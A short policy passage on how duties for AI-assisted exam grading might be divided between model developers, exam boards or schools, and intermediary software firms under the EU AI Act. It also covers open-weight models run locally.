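A company with hundreds of millions of users can't test its model for every grading task, such as marking history essays in Estonia. It doesn't know the mark scheme, the standard or the students, and it often can't tell whether a teacher wants a mark for a certificate or just a second opinion. If the law made the company responsible for every possible use, it might ban grading altogether, and teachers could respond by using chatbots without telling anyone.

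This is a good argument against making the company validate each exam, but not against giving it any duties at all, because companies know that people use their models for grading. Anthropic has counted grading conversations and written a rule for them. It also offers a product for teachers, and can expect some of them to use it for marking. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Free ‘Claude for Teachers’ to Help US Educators* describes the product as planning lessons, writing practice questions and analysing classroom data.

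*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties partly by who controls a risk and who can foresee it. For grading, this suggests that the developer should test for faults likely to appear in many subjects, such as pulling marks towards the middle or penalising informal language. It should also publish the results and announce new versions, since nobody else can. The exam board or school should test the model on its own questions and students, and make sure reviewers have time to read the work. The software firm between them should keep the logs, because it designs the marker's screen.

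Open-weight models need a different split of responsibility between developers and schools. Developers can't monitor or warn everyone who has downloaded a copy, and a school that runs one on its own computers has no company watching for misuse. But the school decides when to change versions, so it can test a model in the spring and use exactly the same one in the summer.
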